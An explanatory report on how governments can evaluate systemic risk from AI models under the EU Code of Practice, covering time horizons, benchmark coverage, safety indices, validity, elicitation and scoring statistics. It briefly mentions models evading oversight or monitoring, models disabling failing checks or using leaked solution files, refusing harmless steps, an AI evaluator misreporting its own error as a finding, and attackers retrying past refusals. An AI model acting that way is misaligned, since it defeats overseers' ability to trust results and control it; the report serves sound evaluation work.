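Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 20-hour horizon and k = 1 completes 80% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 80-hour tasks. A company that needs an 80% success rate can therefore use this model only for tasks that take a person five hours or less.

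*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time-horizon figures, published on 20 November. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth is very fast by any estimate, but the pace depends on the tasks and the period. In 2025, Vanschoren quoted a doubling time of seven months, measured since 2019. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

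Individual horizons are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in both directions. If the November figure of 27 hours is equally uncertain, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 13 to 54 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves would have lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

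Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

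The larger dispute is about work that can't be graded automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR acknowledges on its explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

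*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, since it estimates METR horizons from a general capability index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to statistical error. A government could use the time horizon to track how fast autonomy is growing on well-defined technical work, which includes much hacking. The measure is a poor guide to how much of a research laboratory a model could replace, and it does not measure whether the model would resist its overseers.

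### Harmful manipulation

Under the Code, manipulation is harmful when it distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Tests for it are at an early stage, and it is not obvious what they should count, because the same skill helps a model persuade someone to stop smoking or to hand over their savings. A capability test can measure how many people change their minds, but a propensity test has to establish whether the model lied to them or pressured them.

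Most existing tests don't use real people. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to talk another into giving it money. OpenDeception simulates situations such as telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception, and Vanschoren reports that models in these simulations showed high rates of deceptive intent and success. Such simulations are cheap and harm nobody. However, a language model playing the victim has no real money at stake and may be more or less gullible than a person.

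The British institute has found that models are becoming more persuasive, and that more than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI for company or emotional comfort, so many already have the kind of relationship with AI that a manipulator could exploit. Benchmarks made of single questions can't capture such relationships, which develop over weeks, or show what happens when thousands of accounts send voters slightly different messages.

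### How far existing benchmarks cover these risks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well widely used benchmarks match the Code. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, picked five of the benchmarks reported there, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

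The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as autonomy and tool use, and 9 propensities, such as lawlessness and discriminatory bias. Human experts labelled each of 597 sampled questions with every item on the list that it tests. The researchers then had three language models label the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

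The benchmarks concentrate on a few familiar problems. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions test for hallucination, the tendency to present falsehoods as fact, while 31.2% test for unreliable performance and 17.2% for discriminatory bias. These shares overlap because a question can have several labels. Five items have no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research and development, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between them. Autonomy has only five questions.

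The Code doesn't assign capabilities and propensities to particular risks, so Prandi and colleagues did this themselves and added up the questions for each risk. The last column here shows the questions on the central capability separately.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of the collection | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
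| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation overstates how well benchmarks cover it. About 94% of those questions are counted because they test for hallucination or bias, but getting a history question wrong is not manipulation. The researchers may be right that industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, but that is different from measuring manipulation. The figure for loss of control also overstates coverage. Of its 844 questions, 813 are about misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

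The study has some weaknesses. It counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but the MMLU test has only about 14,000. The rest appear to be practice questions distributed with it. Only about one question in 6,000 concerns offensive hacking, so the sample of 597 probably contained none, and the agreement figures are weak evidence of how well Gemini identifies such questions. The study also leaves out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the study's own survey. The researchers acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR.

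The zeros are still plausible, since exam questions were unlikely to test whether a model can escape its monitors. The study is good evidence about the standard public benchmarks of 2025, but weaker evidence about what evaluators can test more broadly. The November 2026 suite, for example, includes tests for evading monitoring.

### What the EuroSafeAI index can support

One response to this gap is to assemble the best existing safety tests under the Code's headings. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did this for the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The September 2026 version covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

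The researchers first test a model on each item in its original form, but exclude that result from the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. They then alter the item in four ways: they reword it, change its tone, reframe it, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they embed the request in an invented workplace, with documents and pressure to finish the task. Either a fixed rule or a pair of language models grades the responses.

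The dashboard shows these scores by company, with 100 as the safest. They match the index's worst-case rule, which counts only a model's lowest score across the altered versions of each item.

| Company | Overall | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
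| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |

The invented workplace scenarios add information beyond the original published questions. On the original questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 72, a gap of 14 points. In the workplace scenarios, Claude scored 91 and DeepSeek 52, a gap of 39 points.

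Scores under the worst-case rule are 14 to 37 points lower than the averages, but part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model behaves well 90% of the time in each of five versions of an item, and its failures are independent, it behaves well in all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, even with no special weakness. For a risk where one bad answer could be disastrous, the lower figure may still be the relevant one.

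The gap between Anthropic and Mistral on CBRN is far too wide to be explained by grading errors. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI on cyber offence is probably not meaningful. The manipulation column is the least reliable, because rewriting often changed what the item tested. A human checker found that 83% of sampled alterations kept the original harm, but among paraphrased manipulation items only half did, in a sample of just eight pairs.

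A high rating means a company's models mostly behaved well on these items, not that they lack dangerous skills. The models tested do not include Anthropic's Fable or Mythos. Emmerson and colleagues don't offer the index as a measure of legal compliance, but readers could easily take it for one. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

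### What should trigger closer scrutiny?

Testing every model for all four risks would be expensive, so governments have to choose which models to examine closely. One view is that general capability is enough to decide this. The AI Act leans towards this view by using a computing threshold. Capability is harder to remove than a safeguard, and the tests for it are more mature. Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores on safety benchmarks often reflect general capability, in which case selecting models by their safety scores as well might add little.

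Vanschoren proposes a dual trigger that combines high general capability with demonstrated harmful propensity. To keep costs down, he would test in two tiers. Tier 1 would put every general-purpose model through a cheap set of capability benchmarks and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that fall below the capability threshold and show no warning signs would generally be exempt from further tests. All others, along with any model meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would go on to tier 2, which has more rigorous tests for particular risks. An expert group would set the threshold, and officials would update the benchmarks every six months. At the current rate of growth measured by METR, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple between updates.

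Vanschoren doesn't make clear whether a model has to meet both conditions or only one. He writes of a "combination", but he also wants safety benchmarks to identify models that are not among the strongest, which is possible only if harmful propensity alone is enough.

The difference matters for a highly capable model with good safeguards. A trigger based on capability alone would bring it under scrutiny. If both conditions were necessary, good behaviour in tests would exempt the model, possibly from the duties that keep its safeguards in place. That would be unwise, because the British institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Officials would do better to scrutinise models based on capability, then count good safeguards as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A careful developer would still benefit, because its model should pass the later assessment more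 easily.

The EuroSafeAI dashboard lets users choose how much capability should count. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

A strong, well-guarded model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak, poorly guarded one s = 45 and c = 20. If capability doesn't count (w = 0), the strong model rates as safer, at 80 to 45. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the weak model rates as slightly safer, at 60 to 57. No benchmark can determine the right value of w, because that depends on how much one trusts the safeguards to hold.

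The opposite problem is a weaker model with a specific dangerous skill, such as a chatbot that is mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at planning hazardous biological work. A trigger based on general capability would miss it. The dual trigger should catch it if harmful propensity alone is enough, but the two tiers might not. Tier 1 has no test for biological or cyber risks, so the chatbot would be exempt before anyone looked for its dangerous skill, unless its developer had declared a sensitive use. Adding a short set of biology and hacking questions to tier 1 would fix much of this problem with little extra testing.

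Neither version of the trigger measures how widely people use a model. Hacker and colleagues warn that a computing threshold may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure. Vanschoren treats reach as a separate criterion.

The Act's duties on systemic risk may not cover specialised models such as ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. The duties apply only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds this wording ambiguous for biological models, but argues that ESM3 shows many of the features the Act uses to identify systemic risk. If the Commission takes generality to require competence in human language, ESM3 will stay outside the rules whatever its score on a biological benchmark.

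## How is a benchmark built and scored so that a decision can rest on it?

Suppose a regulator has time to examine only a few new models for hacking ability. It gives every model the same 200 security tasks and examines the models that solve at least 75% of them. These figures are invented, but a government building a real benchmark must also pick the tasks, decide how much help each model gets and mark the answers. If a model then scores 70%, officials have to know whether its ability is really below the threshold.

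Government guidance covers most of this work. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, in which a program or another model marks the answers. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. A few weeks later, the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July, the network published *Best Practice*, fuller guidance for outside evaluators that builds mainly on the NIST draft.

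The July guidance assumes that a suitable test already exists, so it doesn't explain how to build one, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the other exclusions: red-team tests, evaluations of agents (models that work through many steps with tools), assessments by experts, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies, and "open-world" evaluations, a newer field. These are serious gaps for a regulator concerned with systemic risk, who needs agent evaluations to test whether a model can carry an intrusion through a whole network, and propensity evaluations to test whether it tends to deceive an overseer. But the guidance is useful for the excluded tests too, because they also need a clear purpose, a fixed procedure and realistic error margins.

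### From the decision to the tasks

Evaluators first decide what the benchmark is for, because its purpose determines what the score has to predict. A ministry comparing two models for office work needs a different test from one that wants early warning of cyberattacks. Evaluators then define the "measurement construct", the specific ability the test is meant to measure.

"Hacking ability" is too vague a construct, so the regulator might define it as the ability to write a working exploit for a known flaw in common server software, within two hours and without internet access. This definition leaves out finding new flaws, avoiding detection and tricking employees into revealing passwords. The Network wants evaluators to state such exclusions and to measure the components of a skill separately. If a task requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it, evaluators can't tell from a failure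 alone which step was too hard.

Most evaluators will then look for an existing benchmark. They should read some of the items themselves, check that the difficulty suits the models, and document how each benchmark relates to their purpose. They also need to know whether leading models already score near the maximum and whether the questions could have leaked into training data.

Outsiders often can't judge a benchmark's quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at eight benchmarks for its October reviews. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a published benchmark is sound.

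If nothing suitable exists, someone has to write new items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google wrote a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people. They collected examples of elementary AI mistakes from social media and other sources, and assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts. Many of these prompts mixed several skills, so the researchers divided the subject into 23 single skills and wrote new questions for each.

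To be included, a question had to test one skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable by ordinary people without expertise. A failure had to look absurd for a highly capable model, and at least one of five existing models had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, with each family built around one original question.

The last filter removed questions that the models on the panel already answered reliably, which keeps the test from being too easy but changes what a score means. A benchmark made of questions that AI models have gotten wrong will exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary tasks. It may also be slightly harder for models related to the five on the panel, since the panel's mistakes helped determine which questions stayed. The regulator would face the same problem if it kept only the security tasks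 that current models fail. Its test would distinguish well between strong models, but a score of 75% would not mean that a model can exploit 75% of flaws.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail in τ-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on customer service. Princeton researchers compared agents' stated confidence with their results to see whether the agents could tell when they were likely to be wrong. Because some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong, an agent that solved one of those tasks and was rightly confident about it looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, scores for this kind of self-knowledge rose for almost every agent, so the original scores partly reflected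 mistakes in the answer key.

Automated marking can also distort a test earlier, when evaluators choose what to measure. The Network warns of pressure to test abilities that a machine can easily score. A program can check whether an exploit runs, but it can't easily check whether an attack plan is sensible. If the regulator tests only exploits for this reason, it should call the result a score for writing exploits, because "cyber risk" covers much more.

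A combined score can hide how well a model performs at the ability that matters. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A regulator concerned with hacking would probably learn more from the software scores than from the overall index, though a direct test of hacking would be better still.

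### External validity

External validity is whether a test result holds outside the test. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Epoch then tried both models, and four others, on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager who relied on the index would have expected the two models to do about equally well.

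An earlier round of the same test, in October, shows what these percentages mean. Epoch gave models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs if an employee had submitted them. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

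Epoch's test has only 11 tasks, so a single task can move a model's average by up to nine points, and the 17-point gap is a rough estimate. The tasks also reflect the work of one small research organisation, and a hospital or a criminal gang would need different skills. Still, the test is good evidence that two models with the same general score can differ a lot in a particular workplace. A regulator should likewise expect that models with the same score on a hacking benchmark can differ a lot in practice, until it has compared the scores with results from realistic attacks.

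NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own tests of AI in the setting where people will use it. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A system goes through several "events", each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to measure. This should improve external validity, because a hospital can test an assistant on its own kinds of cases. But if every organisation designs its own events, the results will be hard to compare, so the method suits a buyer better than a regulator who has to rank many models.

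Validity is also a legal matter for providers in the EU, where the Code of Practice requires evaluations of systemic risk to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help, from designing an evaluation to documenting it.

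### Protocol and elicitation

The test protocol specifies which items to include, how to word the prompts, what settings and tools the model gets, and how to score its output. The same model can get very different scores under different protocols.

The main reason is that testers may not elicit a model's full ability. A model may misunderstand the instructions, refuse, run out of computing time, or give a correct answer in a format that the marking program can't read. Models that reason at length before answering usually do better when testers allow more reasoning, though the benefit depends on the subject. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. The company that hosts a model can also affect the score, since some hosts run compressed versions or limit how much text the model can take in.

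Hong and colleagues describe a case where an AI system made this mistake as an evaluator. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. The system set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A higher limit might have produced quite different results.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model writes a working exploit 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If one success in five is enough, its chance of passing a task is

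1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%

The model is far below a 75% threshold with one attempt and above it with five. Five attempts is the more realistic test for an attacker who can try exploits on a private copy of the target until one works. On a closely watched network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. The number of attempts allowed should therefore depend on the threat model.

A ministry that plans to use one fixed prompt in its own software should compare models on that prompt. But a shared prompt can hide what some models are able to do. Suppose that with a standard prompt, model A solves 72% of the security tasks and model B solves 60%, but with prompts adapted to each, A solves 74% and B solves 80%. An attacker would adapt the prompt, so the standard test would let the more dangerous model through. According to the Network, marking should always be the same for every model,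 but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Testers could still be fair by putting the same effort into each model, for example by allowing the same working time and amount of computing.

Adapting prompts creates a risk of overfitting, in which testers find a prompt that happens to suit the benchmark's questions. If they try 20 equally good prompts and chance shifts each score independently by about three points, the best of the 20 will probably look five or six points better than it really is. That could lift a model's score from 70% to above the 75% threshold.

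The remedy is to adjust prompts on one set of items and report the score on another. As a starting point, the Network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. That split would leave a benchmark of 1,000 items with only 200 to 300 for the final score. The guidance acknowledges in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more than the percentages. A regulator with 1,000 items might do better to tune on 100 or 200 and keep the rest for the final score, because the decision depends on that score's precision.

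Testers also have to record whether safeguards were on. When they test the capabilities of a model with filters like Fable's, this setting could affect the results more than any change of prompt.

### Running, marking and reading the transcripts

Testers should start with small runs to catch faults before spending most of the budget. They can compare these early results with scores published by the developer or other evaluators. A large difference may mean that the host is running a degraded version of the model. For the full run, they keep every input and output, along with the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code. Without this record, a regulator could not repeat the test if a company disputed the result.

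Marking is simple when a program can check the answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators increasingly use another language model as a judge, with a rubric that describes what an answer must contain. Human markers should also mark a representative sample of those answers to check the judge's marks.

Small marking errors can change a decision. If a judge rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, a model that really solves 80% of the tasks will score about 72%. Adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

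Reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did, can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. A score is too high if the model found the answers online, disabled a check that its program was failing, or used a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It is too low if the model refused harmless steps or used the wrong format. The Princeton researchers found from τ-bench transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the accuracy scores did not show. When there are thousands of transcripts, evaluators can use another model to search for suspicious behaviour, but they also have to check a sample of its findings by hand.

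### One-try accuracy and consistency

A model that can do something may not do it every time. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models for consistency. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related prompts in a family.

The difference was much larger for weaker models. When one success in four attempts was enough, 12 representative models scored between 98.5% and 100%, so the test barely distinguished them. Under the stricter rule, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, because only some could answer the questions dependably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model's consistency on pictures may be weak evidence of its consistency on text.

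Researchers at Princeton found something similar in more complicated work. In over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They point out that if an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always fails on the same tasks, its owner can keep it away from them, but if it fails on different tasks each time, its owner can't predict which ones need checking.

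The right measure depends on what a regulator wants to know. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, it should look at the model's best result in several tries. To judge a safeguard, it needs to know how often the safeguard holds on every try. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 97% of the time, independently on each try. The chance that it refuses 20 times in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An attacker who tries 20 times therefore has about a 46% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 3% on a single try.

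### How precise is a score?

Any benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the uncertainty from this selection is roughly

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

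The model that solved 70% of the regulator's 200 tasks has a score with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. This interval includes the 75% threshold, so the result doesn't establish whether the model falls above or below it. If the model had solved 70% of 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the interval about 67% to 73%, which is clearly below the threshold. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so using five times as many tasks cuts its width by only a little more than half.

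The regulator can use power analysis to calculate in advance how many tasks it needs. If a model scores exactly 70%, the regulator needs about 325 tasks for the interval to end below 75%. But a model with a true rate of 70% will score above 70% about half the time by luck. For an 80% chance that the interval ends below 75%, the regulator would need about 660 tasks.

These numbers assume that the tasks are independent, and often they are not. Five tasks may concern the same piece of software, so that a model familiar with it solves all five. Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect. For groups of m related items, it is

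D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Testers multiply the standard error by √D, or equivalently divide the number of items by D.

If the 200 security tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, then D = 3. The 200 tasks contain about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to 59–81%. Even 1,000 tasks in such groups would give an interval from 65% to just under 75%. Writing many variations of one task is an easy way to enlarge a benchmark, but it adds much less precision than writing the same number of independent tasks.

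### These tasks, or all tasks like them?

The regulator cares about the model's ability to exploit flaws in general, and the 200 tasks are only a sample. Evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the given items with the accuracy it would have on the whole population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

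The two have different margins of error. Some of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, and some from the model's inconsistency on the same task. For benchmark accuracy only the inconsistency matters, because the tasks are fixed. Call the variance between tasks B and the variance within tasks W. If testers run each of n tasks k times, then

- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nk)
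- standard error of generalized accuracy = √(B / n + W / nk)

Suppose the model's 70% score comes from 200 tasks run five times each, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. The interval for benchmark accuracy is 68.5% to 71.5%, well below the threshold. For generalized accuracy it is 64.4% to 75.6%, which includes the threshold. The regulator can be confident that the model falls short of 75% on these 200 tasks, but not across all tasks like them. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from B, so the regulator needs more tasks; running the same ones more often would hardly help.

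NIST warns in *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A regulator that ranks models by benchmark score could therefore judge one model more dangerous than another only because of which questions the benchmark happened to include.

Keller and colleagues also try a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version,

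P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and if it falls short by 1, the chance is 27%. The method usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

It can also expose problems with the questions. The researchers applied it to results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different things, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. This is a reason for regulators not to set a threshold by human judgement alone, such as "the model must not solve tasks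 that experts label hard".

An average score also doesn't show where its uncertainty comes from. Models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and the other on whether logical arguments are valid. They were fairly consistent when they repeated the same table question but varied more from question to question, while the logical arguments showed the opposite pattern. To get a more precise score, it would help more to add questions to the table set and to repeat the existing questions in the logic set.

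### The cost of false alarms and misses

The regulator needs a rule for acting on a score, however precise the score is. In a false alarm, officials examine a model that is below the danger threshold. Testers lose time they could have spent on a riskier model, and the developer may have to delay the release, so hospitals and other defenders wait longer for a useful tool. In a miss, a dangerous model avoids examination, and if its developer then publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

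The regulator could examine every model that scores at least 75%. It could instead require strong evidence of danger and examine only models whose whole 95% interval is above 75%. Or it could require strong evidence of safety and exempt only models whose whole interval is below 75%. The table shows how these rules would work with 200 independent tasks, for a model whose true success rate is 70% and one whose true rate is 80%.

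| Rule | False alarm: chance of examining the 70% model | Miss: chance of not examining the 80% model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 75% | 7% | 3% |
| Whole interval above 75% | Under 0.1% | 53% |
| Any part of the interval at or above 75% | 65% | Under 0.1% |

Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce an effect. A regulator that required equally strong evidence of danger would miss the 80% model more than half the time. With 1,000 tasks, the tradeoff is much less severe. Under the second rule, the regulator would miss the 80% model about 3% of the time, and under the third, it would examine the 70% model about 6% of the time.

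Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and officials think that a model has probability q of being dangerous, they should examine it when

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, decision-makers should examine any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. To estimate that chance, they need to consider the benchmark score together with how earlier models performed and what else they know about this one. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a political judgement, since the people harmed by a delay are mostly not the ones who would suffer from an attack.

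The Network mentions this trade-off only briefly, using hiring software as an example. A company that cares most about not overlooking strong candidates should choose a different measure from one that cares most about filtering out unqualified ones. The Network also suggests screening with automated tests and having people review some of the results, which fits the regulator's problem well.

Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and can solve 80% of the tasks, while the other 95 can solve 70%. Under the cautious third rule, the regulator would pick out all 5 dangerous models and about 62 of the others. It could then give those 67 models a second test with 1,000 new tasks and examine in depth only those that score at least 75%. This would rule out almost all of the 62 while keeping almost all of the 5 dangerous models. The second test would cost far less than examining all 67 in depth.

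The published result should state the test conditions along with the score. The regulator could report, for example, that the model solved 70% of 200 known-flaw tasks in one attempt each, without internet access and with safeguards off, and that the 95% interval for similar tasks is 64% to 76%. The regulator should choose its decision rule before testing begins, because officials who had already seen the score could choose a rule to justify either decision. The Network considers such preregistration best practice, and describes evaluators agreeing on their experiments and even drafting the report before they gain access to the model.

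## How does evaluating systemic risk differ from testing a single model?

A benchmark score describes how a model performed on certain tasks. Evaluating systemic risk requires working out how the model could contribute to large-scale harm, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Two models may both solve 70% of the same 200 hacking tasks, but if one company sells its model to a few hundred vetted security firms and the other publishes its model's weights, the second model is much more dangerous because any criminal group with enough computing power can run it.

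The most detailed public procedure for evaluating systemic risk is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission considers the chapter relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Some studies of the Code describe an earlier version. Vanschoren, for example, counts 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft, while the final text of July 2025 has 10.

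| | Benchmark | Systemic-risk evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Performance on fixed tasks | Paths from the model to a large-scale harm |
| Reach and access | Usually left out | Number of users, way of release, tools, strength of attackers and defenders |
| Result | A score with a margin of error | An estimate of probability and severity |
| Repetition | Optional | Before release, after important changes, and usually every six months for a provider's best models |
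| Last step | Comparison with other models or a threshold | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Besides the four risks that the Code requires them to assess, providers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, loss of privacy and concentration of power. To decide which of these are systemic, providers consider whether the harm could happen faster than anyone could respond, trigger further harms or be irreversible, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage.

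Many sources of risk lie outside the model. The Code's list includes the tools a model can use, how closely people supervise it, how easily attackers can remove its guardrails, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. These conditions can change quickly. If a company connects its chatbot to customers' email accounts, the chatbot's benchmark scores stay the same, but an attacker who hijacks it can now send fraudulent messages to all their contacts.

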